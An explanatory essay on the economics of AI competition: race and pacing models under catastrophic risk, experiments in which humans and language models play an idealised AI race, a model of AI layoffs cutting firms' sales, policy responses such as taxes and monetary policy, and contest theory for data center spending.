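Companies seldom claim that they would race even if everyone else stopped. More often, they defend their speed by pointing to a rival that would press ahead without them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace versions of this argument to Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

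- If we hold back, a rival will build the technology about as soon.
- Its version will be at least as dangerous as ours.
- Coming second would cost us most of the prize.
- Nobody can get all the firms to hold back together.

This argument makes no difference to a firm in a prisoner's dilemma, which would hurry anyway. It matters to a firm in an assurance game, but with the payoffs in the second prize table, such a firm should hurry only if the chance that a rival will go ahead is above 43%.

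A company that hurries because a rival is close may also help that rival catch up. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, competitors rapidly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up.

If one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they should do so if the company can credibly commit to a slower and safer pace. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. In that model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the period would stretch to 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. If only one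 company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

The premise about danger is stronger if one company really is more careful than the rest. In Tan's model, a player that thinks its own AI is safer has an extra reason to go first, equal to the size of the disaster, D, times the difference in the probability of safety. With D = 500 and a difference of 10 percentage points, that extra reason is worth 50. The size of the disaster then matters again, but a larger disaster gives the player more reason to hurry. Two companies can each believe that their own AI is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong. A company should also compare its rival's AI with the one it would build in a hurry, because rushing reduces the safety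 advantage that was its reason for going first.

How much a company loses by coming second is uncertain. Lawfare points out that AI competition has no finish line, and that few AI products become more valuable as more people use them, an effect that would let a first mover stay dominant. In Tan's formula, the advantage of going first disappears as S approaches one half. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early when moving first is an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

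If all four premises are true, each firm has a reason to go ahead even though none has reason to like the result. A company that uses this argument to defend its speed should welcome an enforceable limit that binds its rivals as well as itself. It could oppose a limit that left out a dangerous competitor, such as one in another country, without contradicting itself.

### Firms that police themselves

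Some executives see less need for a joint limit. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. The reasoning is that a company with an unsafe product will lose customers, so it will fix the product without an agreement. Meta held back on its own in this case, but the delay doesn't show what it would do if waiting meant losing a decisive lead.

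The argument works best for harms that customers notice and can trace to the right company. If a coding assistant deletes a client's files, the client can cancel the contract and sue. The company bears much of the cost, so it has good reason to test the product first. Even then, competitive pressure can outweigh that reason. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of Ford, which planned to design and manufacture a new car in only 25 months, and whose president liked to say "Safety doesn't sell". Another of its examples is Boeing, which was competing with Airbus and tried to get an updated airliner to market as quickly as possible.

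A company has less incentive to prevent harm when the victims are not its customers. Someone who loses her savings to a fraudster using an AI model has no subscription to cancel, and she may not know which company made the model. If thousands of people suffer similar losses, the damages could exceed what the company can pay. An accident during training could also do harm before the company has a product to sell.

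Fear of losing money may not stop a race either. The firms competing for the prize of 100 already stand to lose everything in a disaster, yet at the lower level of risk they still hurry. When one firm hurries and the other is careful, the hurrying firm gains 20.5 after allowing for the extra danger to itself. Its rival loses 30.5, but the first firm would not count that loss however much attention it paid to its own.

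## When rivals hold each other to a safer pace

The two firms competing for the prize of 100 each choose once between care and haste, and neither can react to the other. AI developers, however, can change speed at any time and see at least some of what their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine whether two firms that care only about profit would, under these conditions, keep each other to a safe pace without government rules.

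### A race against a moving safety line

In the model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and the institutions that deal with AI improve at a steady speed, g, which is slower than full speed. At any given time, they can cope with AI up to a certain capability, and this safety line rises at speed g.

The firms face no danger while both stay on or below the line. Once either firm is above it, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, and it continues during a pause until the line catches up with that firm. Economists measure this danger by its hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. A hazard of 0.04 a year means roughly a 4% chance of disaster in the coming year.

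Until a disaster happens, a firm earns

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

so its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which a firm develops at full speed whatever happens, with pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level advance to the safety line and then rise with it at speed g. If they are already a short way past the line, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm is ahead, the other develops at full speed to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

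Suppose both firms start level on the line. Pacing gives them slower growth and no danger, while racing gives them faster growth and a hazard, h. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth

both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + h)

as a multiple of its current yearly profit. Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up by pacing. If the hazard rises as the firms move further past the line, h is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

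With a discount rate of 0.10, α − β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, profits grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both pace. Pacing is therefore worth more than racing when the hazard is above the cut-off of 0.03. Pacing is worth 14.3 years of current profit, while racing is worth 12.5 years if the hazard is 0.04 and 16.7 years if it is 0.02.

At a hazard of 0.02, the owners gain by racing, so they are not acting against their own long-run interests. But ten years of racing would bring an 18% chance of a disaster that pacing would avoid, and the public bears that risk too. Suppose a disaster costs the public K times one firm's current yearly profit. Discounted at the same 10%, the expected cost is K/6, while the two firms together gain 4.8. Society loses on balance if K exceeds about 29, leaving aside what customers gain from faster progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms ignore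 such losses, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took them into account.

### Why firms may race even when pacing pays more

Above the hazard cut-off of 0.03, both firms would rather pace together than race together. Even then, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.

When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone gets no such relief. It gives up (1 − g)α of growth, so it holds back against a rival that always races only if

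h > (1 − g)α

If α is 0.10 and β is 0.04, this second cut-off is 0.05. The comparison is for a firm that is ahead, since a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. The rival would still be above the line.

The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to these numbers. The fourth column shows what staying on the line is worth to a leading firm if its rival races but never catches up.

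| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader stays on the line alone | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 11.1 | Racing |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.02, a firm can get at least 16.7 by racing, whatever its rival does, so it won't accept 14.3. At a hazard of 0.06, a leader facing a racing rival does better by staying on the line for a while, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

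At 0.04, the firms are in much the same position as in an assurance game. If they expect each other to race, they race and get 12.5, an eighth less than they would get by pacing. They are still better off than if nobody had invented the technology, because a disaster in this model ends their profits but does them no other harm.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop past the line than by pacing, if profits grow fast enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard. An agreement that maximized their joint profit would then include some risk of disaster, so it would not make everyone else safe.

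Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, because firms that keep to the line give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cut-offs would fall to 0.015 and 0.025. At a hazard of 0.02, pacing would be worth 18.2 and racing 16.7, so firms that previously had reason only to race could hold each other to the line. But Fudenberg and Koh take g as given, so they leave open who would pay for the research.

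### The leader has to wait

The leading firm gives up the most under pacing, because it has to let its rival catch up. Suppose the hazard is 0.04 and the leading firm is on the line, a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If it stays on the line, the rival catches up in two years.

If the rival then paces too, waiting is worth 13.8 to the leader. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has traded its advantage for two safe years, and waiting is worth 12.3. Racing from the start is worth 12.5. The leader therefore risks 0.2 to gain 1.3, and should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 15% likely to pace once they are level.

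A longer lead makes waiting less attractive. With these numbers, a firm more than about four and a half years ahead would keep racing even if it fully trusted its rival. It would keep to the safer pace whatever its lead only if the hazard were above 0.05.

Firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are level but already past the line, they must first go through a pause in which their profits stop growing and the danger continues. At a hazard of 0.04, they prefer this to racing if the pause would last no more than about two years, which is the pause they would need after racing for about two years past the line. Beyond that point, both would rather race for good, although they would have earned more by pacing from the start.

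### What the firms need to know

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress at once and can respond before the rival builds up a lead. This corresponds to a delay of zero in detecting cheating in the repeated-game condition. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a lag of L.

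A firm can now race in secret while its rival keeps to the safer pace. When the rival finds out, after a lag of L, the cheater is ahead by (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms are at full speed. A longer lag gives the cheater a larger lasting lead, which makes the safer pace harder to sustain.

The more the firms gain from pacing, the longer a lag in detecting cheating they can tolerate. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.04, a firm gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than about nine years. At a hazard of 0.031, where pacing is barely better than racing, nine months is enough. AI companies may move much faster than this. If the same rates applied per month instead of per year, the limits would be about nine months in the first case and three weeks in the second.

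Firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag if the hazard is at least 0.05, but cannot sustain it at all if the hazard is below 0.03. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag.

The firms also need to know where the safety line is, and Fudenberg and Koh assume they do. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, found that when countries negotiate emissions cuts, a treaty can easily keep them below the threshold for catastrophe if they know where it is and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. If they are unsure where the threshold lies, their cooperation typically collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

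AI developers are in the harder position because nobody has measured the capability at which current safety methods would fail. A company that wants to go faster can sincerely place that threshold higher than its rival does. The comparison is imperfect, because crossing Barrett's threshold triggers the catastrophe, whereas AI companies that cross theirs can still pause, which may give them more room to correct a mistake.

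A third company could also undo the arrangement by racing past the line, since the other two would then be in danger whether or not they waited.

### An experimental race with real money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved in a simpler race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each person played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

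The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, but they raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. Players who lost the race faced no setback. For a winner, the chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

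The round payoffs were:

| Your choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe is the dominant strategy, like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. But the players get 2 each if both choose Unsafe and only 1 each if both show restraint. Game theorists call this a deadlock game. In any single round, following self-interest doesn't leave both players worse off than joint restraint would.

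A trap can arise only over the whole race, through the prize and the setback. An average race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe each expect half the prize plus 9, or 59. Two who always choose Unsafe each expect half the prize plus 18, or 68, reduced by the risk of a setback, p:

(1 − p) × 68

This falls below 59 once p exceeds about 13%. With the 10% cap, two players who always chose Unsafe would each expect 61.2, so that choice was right even for the two of them together. They would each expect 27.2 with the 60% cap and only 6.8 with the 90% cap.

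If players could only choose Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma for caps between about 13% and 51%, and an assurance game for caps between about 51% and 92%. The researchers' three caps all lie outside the prisoner's dilemma range. But players can mix their choices, and a single Unsafe move is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe, which makes edging ahead tempting even when the cap is very high. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, for example, that one move carries a 10% risk of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying level.

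### How people responded to risk and to each other

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time with the 10% cap and 56% of the time with each of the higher caps. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They had also predicted that a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

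The gaps between the 10% cap and the others were larger, at 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. But the researchers added the 10% condition later, with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of that group and 23% of the group with the 60% cap. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

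Participants reacted more clearly to their opponents' choices. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it next were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the study's title that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After rounds in which only the participant chose Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

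The most useful result for companies is that people tended to match a rival's recklessness, whatever their own taste for risk. Chief executives might do the same, and if so, other companies could copy a shortcut they see a rival take. The experiment cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. The participants also couldn't talk to each other or sign an agreement, had no board to answer to, and were playing for a few pounds.

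The setback also differs from the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where one firm's recklessness endangers both. In the experiment, the setback threatened only the player who had been reckless, and only if that player won or tied. When the cap was high, staying slightly behind could be the safest course. The results therefore don't test whether shared danger would lead rivals to hold each other to a safer pace.

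### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, in the race. Two of the team had already run the experiment with people. The team compared the first five rounds of 60 runs per model with the first five rounds played by 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
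| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but different ways of playing can produce similar averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found that people used all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fit just three. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was a weak predictor for both GPT models.

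When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's record in this game may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than any lasting disposition. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to their choices.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking choice is weak evidence that a model has weighed the prize against the risk.

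The team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs and prompt length also changed, so the races cannot isolate the effect of an extra rival.

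## Replacing workers who are also customers

Replacing workers with AI can hurt companies as a group even if nothing goes wrong, unlike a race to build dangerous AI. Workers who lose their pay buy less, mostly from companies other than their old employer. Economists call this effect on other companies a demand externality. If every company replaces staff, each may lose more in sales than it saves in wages.

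Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas modeled this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the paper that prompted Ganz to revisit Marx's account of competition. In their model, firms lay off workers even when they fully foresee the loss of customers. Both workers and owners end up worse off than if the firms had all held back.

### How the model works

A number of equal firms, N, sell to the same customers. An employee costs w, and AI that does the same job costs c, so replacing her saves s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ of their income on these firms' products. A worker who loses her job recovers a share η of her old pay, through a new job or benefits. Each replacement therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by

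ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms divide sales equally, so the one that replaced her loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest.

The model also assumes that each further job is harder to automate than the last. A firm that automates a share α of its jobs pays an adjustment cost of kα²/2, averaged over all its jobs. Its profit per job changes by

sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2

where ᾱ is the average share that all the firms automate. Automating slightly more brings a saving of s per job, an adjustment cost of kα, and a loss of ℓ/N in the firm's own sales. The firm stops when these balance, while a group that chose together would count the whole loss of sales:

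each firm alone: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

joint optimum: α = (s − ℓ)/k

A share below 0 means no automation, and a share above 1 means full automation. Rivals' choices don't appear in the first formula, so a firm's best choice doesn't depend on how much the others automate.

Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven firms, in which a worker is paid 1 and AI does the same job for 0.30. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. Replacing a worker therefore saves a firm 0.70 and reduces total sales by 0.35, but that loss is spread across all seven firms, so the firm itself bears only 0.05. Each further replacement also costs more to carry out, at a rate set by k, which is 1 here. Under these assumptions, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although the owners would all earn more if every firm automated 35%.

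The next table applies the profit formula to one firm's choice.

| Change in the firm's profit per job | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| Firm automates 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

The firm does better at 65% in both columns. When all seven firms choose 65%, each gains 0.016 per job, about a quarter of the 0.061 it could have gained.

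Workers lose more than owners when automation rises from 35% of jobs, the joint optimum, to 65%, the level reached when each firm chooses for itself. Workers' average income per original job, including what replaced workers recover, is 1 without automation, 0.755 at 35%, and 0.545 at 65%. This increase costs workers 0.21 per job and owners 0.045. The joint optimum is best only for owners, because workers would prefer no automation unless somebody compensated them.

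### Whether owners would be better off without AI

The owners in the example do worse than under joint restraint but slightly better than if AI had never existed. Whether they could end up worse off than without AI depends on what AI costs and how hard it is to adopt.

Without adjustment costs, each firm automates either everything or nothing. It automates everything if s is greater than ℓ/N, and this harms the owners as a group only if s is less than ℓ. Dividing by s gives

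1 < ℓ/s < N

which is the same range as in the arithmetic of the trap, with ℓ/s as the total cost of an action that earns 1. With the example's wages and spending, s has to be below 0.35, so owners lose only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage. If it costs 30%, full automation is also the joint optimum and there is no gap.

Adjustment costs make a loss more likely. The profit formula then puts owners below the no-automation level whenever

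s < (2 − 1/N)ℓ

as long as the firms automate some jobs but not all. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.65, so AI that costs more than 35% of the wage is expensive enough. The table shows the change in owners' profit per job at four prices.

| Cost of AI, with a wage of 1 | No adjustment cost: firms choose alone | No adjustment cost: joint optimum | k = 1: firms choose alone | k = 1: joint optimum |
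|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.106 | 0.151 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.044 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.034 | 0 |

If AI costs 0.60 per job, replacing a worker saves 0.40 and reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.35, so the group gains 0.05 if adoption is free. With adjustment costs, the firms would do best as a group if each automated 5% of its jobs. Instead, each automates 35% and spends more on the changeover than the group gains from it.

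Owners are therefore unlikely to regret AI if it is very cheap. A bigger danger for them is AI just good enough that each firm goes through a costly reorganization to take sales from the others.

### AI that produces more than the worker did

When AI gets cheaper, the share of work each firm automates and the share that would be best for the firms jointly rise by the same amount. The gap between them stays at 30 percentage points as long as neither share reaches 0% or 100%. Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap widens when AI also produces more than the person it replaces.

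A firm with more output to sell can take a larger share of customers' spending. If all seven firms expand equally, though, their shares don't change. Total spending still depends on people's incomes, so prices fall in proportion to the extra output and the firms' combined revenue is no higher. The level of automation that is best for the firms as a group stays at 35%, but each firm now has another reason to automate.

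The effect can be large. Suppose people outside the firms' workforce spend 1.5 per job on the firms' products, and AI produces 10% more than a worker. By the model's formulas, each firm then automates 79% of its jobs instead of 65%, and its owners go from 0.016 per job above the no-automation level to 0.034 below it.

This result concerns profits. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that lower prices let each dollar buy more, so they don't claim that more productive AI leaves society worse off on balance.

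### What a tax or an agreement would change

In the example, the Pigouvian tax is 0.30 per automated job, which equals the sales that the other six firms lose. A firm that pays the tax saves only 0.40 per replacement, so it automates 35% of its jobs, which is the joint optimum.

Owners gain from the tax only if they get the money back. Each firm pays the tax on 35% of its jobs, an average of 0.105 across all its jobs. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, owners keep the full 0.061. If the money goes elsewhere, they lose 0.044, compared with the 0.016 they earned without the tax. Even if workers received the revenue in equal payments and spent half of it on the firms' products, owners would earn only about 0.009. They may therefore agree that there is too much automation and still oppose the tax.

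A tax on profits would not reduce automation in the model, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, raises a firm's sales no matter how much it automates, so it doesn't change the decision either.

An agreement among some of the firms helps a little. If four firms maximized their combined profit, each would automate 50% and gain 0.028 per job, while the other three would stay at 65% and gain 0.046. A member that left would gain 0.031, even after the remaining three adjusted, so each member does better by leaving. With these numbers, the largest agreement that no member would gain by leaving has three firms, which each automate 55%.

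Repeated dealings could support a wider agreement. A company earns 0.106 by cheating, 0.061 under joint restraint, and 0.016 after a return to unrestrained automation. With these payoffs, the earlier condition for restraint requires a δ of 0.5 if rivals discover cheating after one period. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that companies could meet such a condition in practice. Rivals can't easily see how many tasks a company has automated, and a threat to punish it later does not undo an investment it has already made.

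The abstract of the March 2026 version concludes that "only" a Pigouvian tax can eliminate the problem. That is too strong even within the model, where the problem also disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. The version of the abstract that Ganz quoted in August omits "only" and describes the setting as "a transitioning economy", which suggests a period when workers have yet to find comparable jobs.

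### Where the lost spending might come from instead

The seven-firm example depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is true of few industries. If the share were 2%, each replacement would reduce the industry's sales by only 0.014, and the firms would automate 69.8% of jobs, compared with a joint optimum of 68.6%. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others, so a model of a single industry understates the total harm. If so, an agreement within one industry would accomplish little, and the argument has to hold for the whole economy, which has other sources of spending.

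New jobs are one such source. In an essay reported by Fortune (2026), investors at the venture capital firm a16z call fears of mass unemployment a "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. They argue that when technology makes one thing cheaper, people want other things, and somebody has to supply them.

In the model, η is the share of pay that displaced workers recover. If η is 0.9, the gap in the example shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 4. If η is 1.2, because workers move to better-paid jobs, each firm's automation raises its rivals' sales and firms automate too little, choosing 71% when the joint optimum is 80%.

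Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to higher wages eventually, but they expect η to be below 1 in the meantime. They cite a 1993 study in which Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found large and lasting earnings losses among displaced workers. This evidence is relevant but incomplete, because even if a laid-off clerk never regains her old salary, new businesses may hire other people, whose wages also support sales.

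In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) treats the outcome as depending on whether new tasks for people keep pace with lost jobs. They may keep pace, or workers' share of national income may settle at a lower level. In the worst case, weak sales push firms to automate even faster and that share collapses. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. The exact boundary between a lower share and a collapse deserves little weight, because faster displacement increases stability in the paper's formula but threatens it in the accompanying text.

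Owners are customers too, but in the example with adjustment costs, if they spent half their profits on the seven firms' products, each firm would reduce automation only from 65% to 61%, because most of what its owners spend, like most of what its workers spend, goes to rival firms. Without adjustment costs, when s is less than ℓ, owners would have to spend more than they save from automation to prevent a loss. The model also omits any spending by AI suppliers and their staff from the 0.30 they receive for each automated job.

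Lower wages could slow automation by making workers cheaper to keep. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 46% of jobs and the joint optimum would be 22%, so the gap would narrow to 24 percentage points. Firms would stop automating only if the wage fell to about 0.32, barely above the price of the AI. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic resolution, since the workers who kept their jobs would have little to spend.

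The economist Brian Albrecht puts more weight on prices. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, he responds to an essay about a spiral of AI layoffs with "no natural brake" by arguing that prices are the brake. Falk and Tsoukalas's model cannot test this properly because it fixes both the share of income that workers spend on the industry and the amount that outsiders spend there. If cheaper products attracted money that people would otherwise have saved or spent elsewhere, the firms' revenue could recover.

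Albrecht also notes that the largest cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, which adds to demand. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of the American economy. In the model, firms' investment in a new technology does not cause an immediate slump, because demand and inflation rise before the productivity gains arrive.

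Not all of that money reaches domestic firms. The economist Jason Furman estimated that the AI boom was adding 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to growth, but that about 75% of data center investment was imported, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. An investment boom can also end before displaced workers have found other jobs. Furman feared that companies would use a recession to make AI layoffs permanent.

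### What a central bank could do

Whether automation causes an economy-wide slump also depends on how governments and central banks respond. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and wealthy owners save part of their income. In this model, automation can reduce sales and profits at all firms if policy doesn't react, even though it makes production more efficient.

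Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60% of it. If automation lowers their share to 50%, their income falls to 50, and total spending drops unless owners consume or invest enough to replace the missing 10. But if output grows to 120, a 50% share again gives workers 60, and they gain if output grows further.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank can bring about that growth by keeping interest rates low enough for full employment. The same automation then produces a boom, driven at first by investment. Workers' consumption later rises too, because they receive a smaller share of a much larger output.

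The central bank may not be able to maintain full employment. Automation reduces firms' need for labor, so real wages have to fall at first to keep everyone employed. Since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, the bank must accept higher inflation to bring real wages down. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which the bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor, which would support workers' incomes and reduce inflation.

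They do not consider a slump the most likely outcome. Their results support the basic mechanism of *The AI Layoff Trap* but weaken its conclusion that only a tax on automation could fix the problem. Good macroeconomic policy could keep total sales from falling even if no firm limited its automation for its rivals' sake.

Besides lost sales, the risk of revolt might give owners as a class a reason to want less automation than their firms choose. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) examine this risk in *Automation and Repression*. Each firm's automation raises capital's share of income, and greater inequality makes a successful revolt more likely, but no firm takes its own contribution to that risk into account. A state acting for capital owners would therefore limit automation. It could also share income with workers or repress them, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it prefers repression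 unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. Repression then allows more automation, so the owners would solve their collective problem at the workers' expense.

### Layoffs, young workers and profits so far

Several companies have cited AI when announcing large job cuts. Salesforce's chief executive confirmed 4,000 layoffs in September 2025 and said the company needed fewer people because of AI, CNBC reported. *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (Brunner, 2026) lists later cuts of 40% of the workforce at Block and 16% at Snap, along with 30,000 jobs at Amazon within months.

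It is unclear how many of these jobs AI replaced. Brunner argues that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting the mistake, using AI as what one executive called "air cover". Employers have reason to blame AI for the cuts, since investors may prefer a company that is adopting AI to one that misjudged its hiring. The consultancy Oxford Economics found that firms "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale", according to Planet Earth and Beyond's *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed*.

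The research firm Forrester reported that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026). Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, but to hire offshore or at lower wages. Workers who return at lower pay recover only part of their former spending, and jobs that move abroad may restore none of it to local businesses.

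The effects on employment are easier to see among young people. Dagens PS's *Sociologen* reports on a Swedish study by researchers at Örebro University, the institute Ratio and elsewhere that compared jobs at the same employer. They found that by early 2025, after the launch of ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by up to 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. One of the researchers, Magnus Lodefalk, attributed the decline at least partly to generative AI. The comparison rules out problems that affect a whole company equally, but not other changes in demand for the exposed occupations. Dagens PS also reports that no broad effect on Swedish employment was visible yet in November 2026.

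Chen reports early evidence that US wages in occupations exposed to AI have weakened relative to others. If employers stop hiring before they start firing, the damage will be slow to appear in layoff figures. Chen also warns that well-paid office workers are heavily exposed to AI and important to sales, since the top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47% to 65% of consumer spending.

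This does not show that layoffs are reducing companies' profits. Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of their mechanism would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but they acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale or speed needed for this. Higher profits at a company that has just cut staff would not refute their argument, because a firm that automates before its rivals gains the most.

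Even an industry-wide rise in profits could be consistent with the model. In the seven-firm example, profits rise until the firms have automated 35% of their jobs, then fall, but at 65% they are still slightly above their starting level. A useful test would follow whole industries for several years and separate the effect of lost customers from that of an ordinary recession. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where companies are already replacing staff.

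## Building more capacity than the industry can use at a profit

Layoffs can hurt companies by shrinking the market they share, but investment can hurt them even in a growing market if each company buys equipment mainly to win customers that a rival would otherwise serve. Owners have a lot at stake, since four American companies alone plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, largely on data centers and the chips inside them.

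### Spending to win a fixed prize

Economists speak of a contest when competitors spend money to win a prize and the losers don't get their money back. In the standard version, a company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, as if each dollar bought one lottery ticket. If the prize is worth V, a company that spends G out of a total of T expects

V × G/T − G

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by about (T − G)/T², so it goes on spending until V(T − G)/T² falls to 1. For n equal companies, Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives

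spending per company: V(n − 1)/n²

total spending: V(n − 1)/n

expected profit per company: V/n²

If four companies compete for a market worth 100, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so its expected profit is 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. If all four had spent only a token amount, their chances would have been the same and each would have had an expected profit of almost 25.

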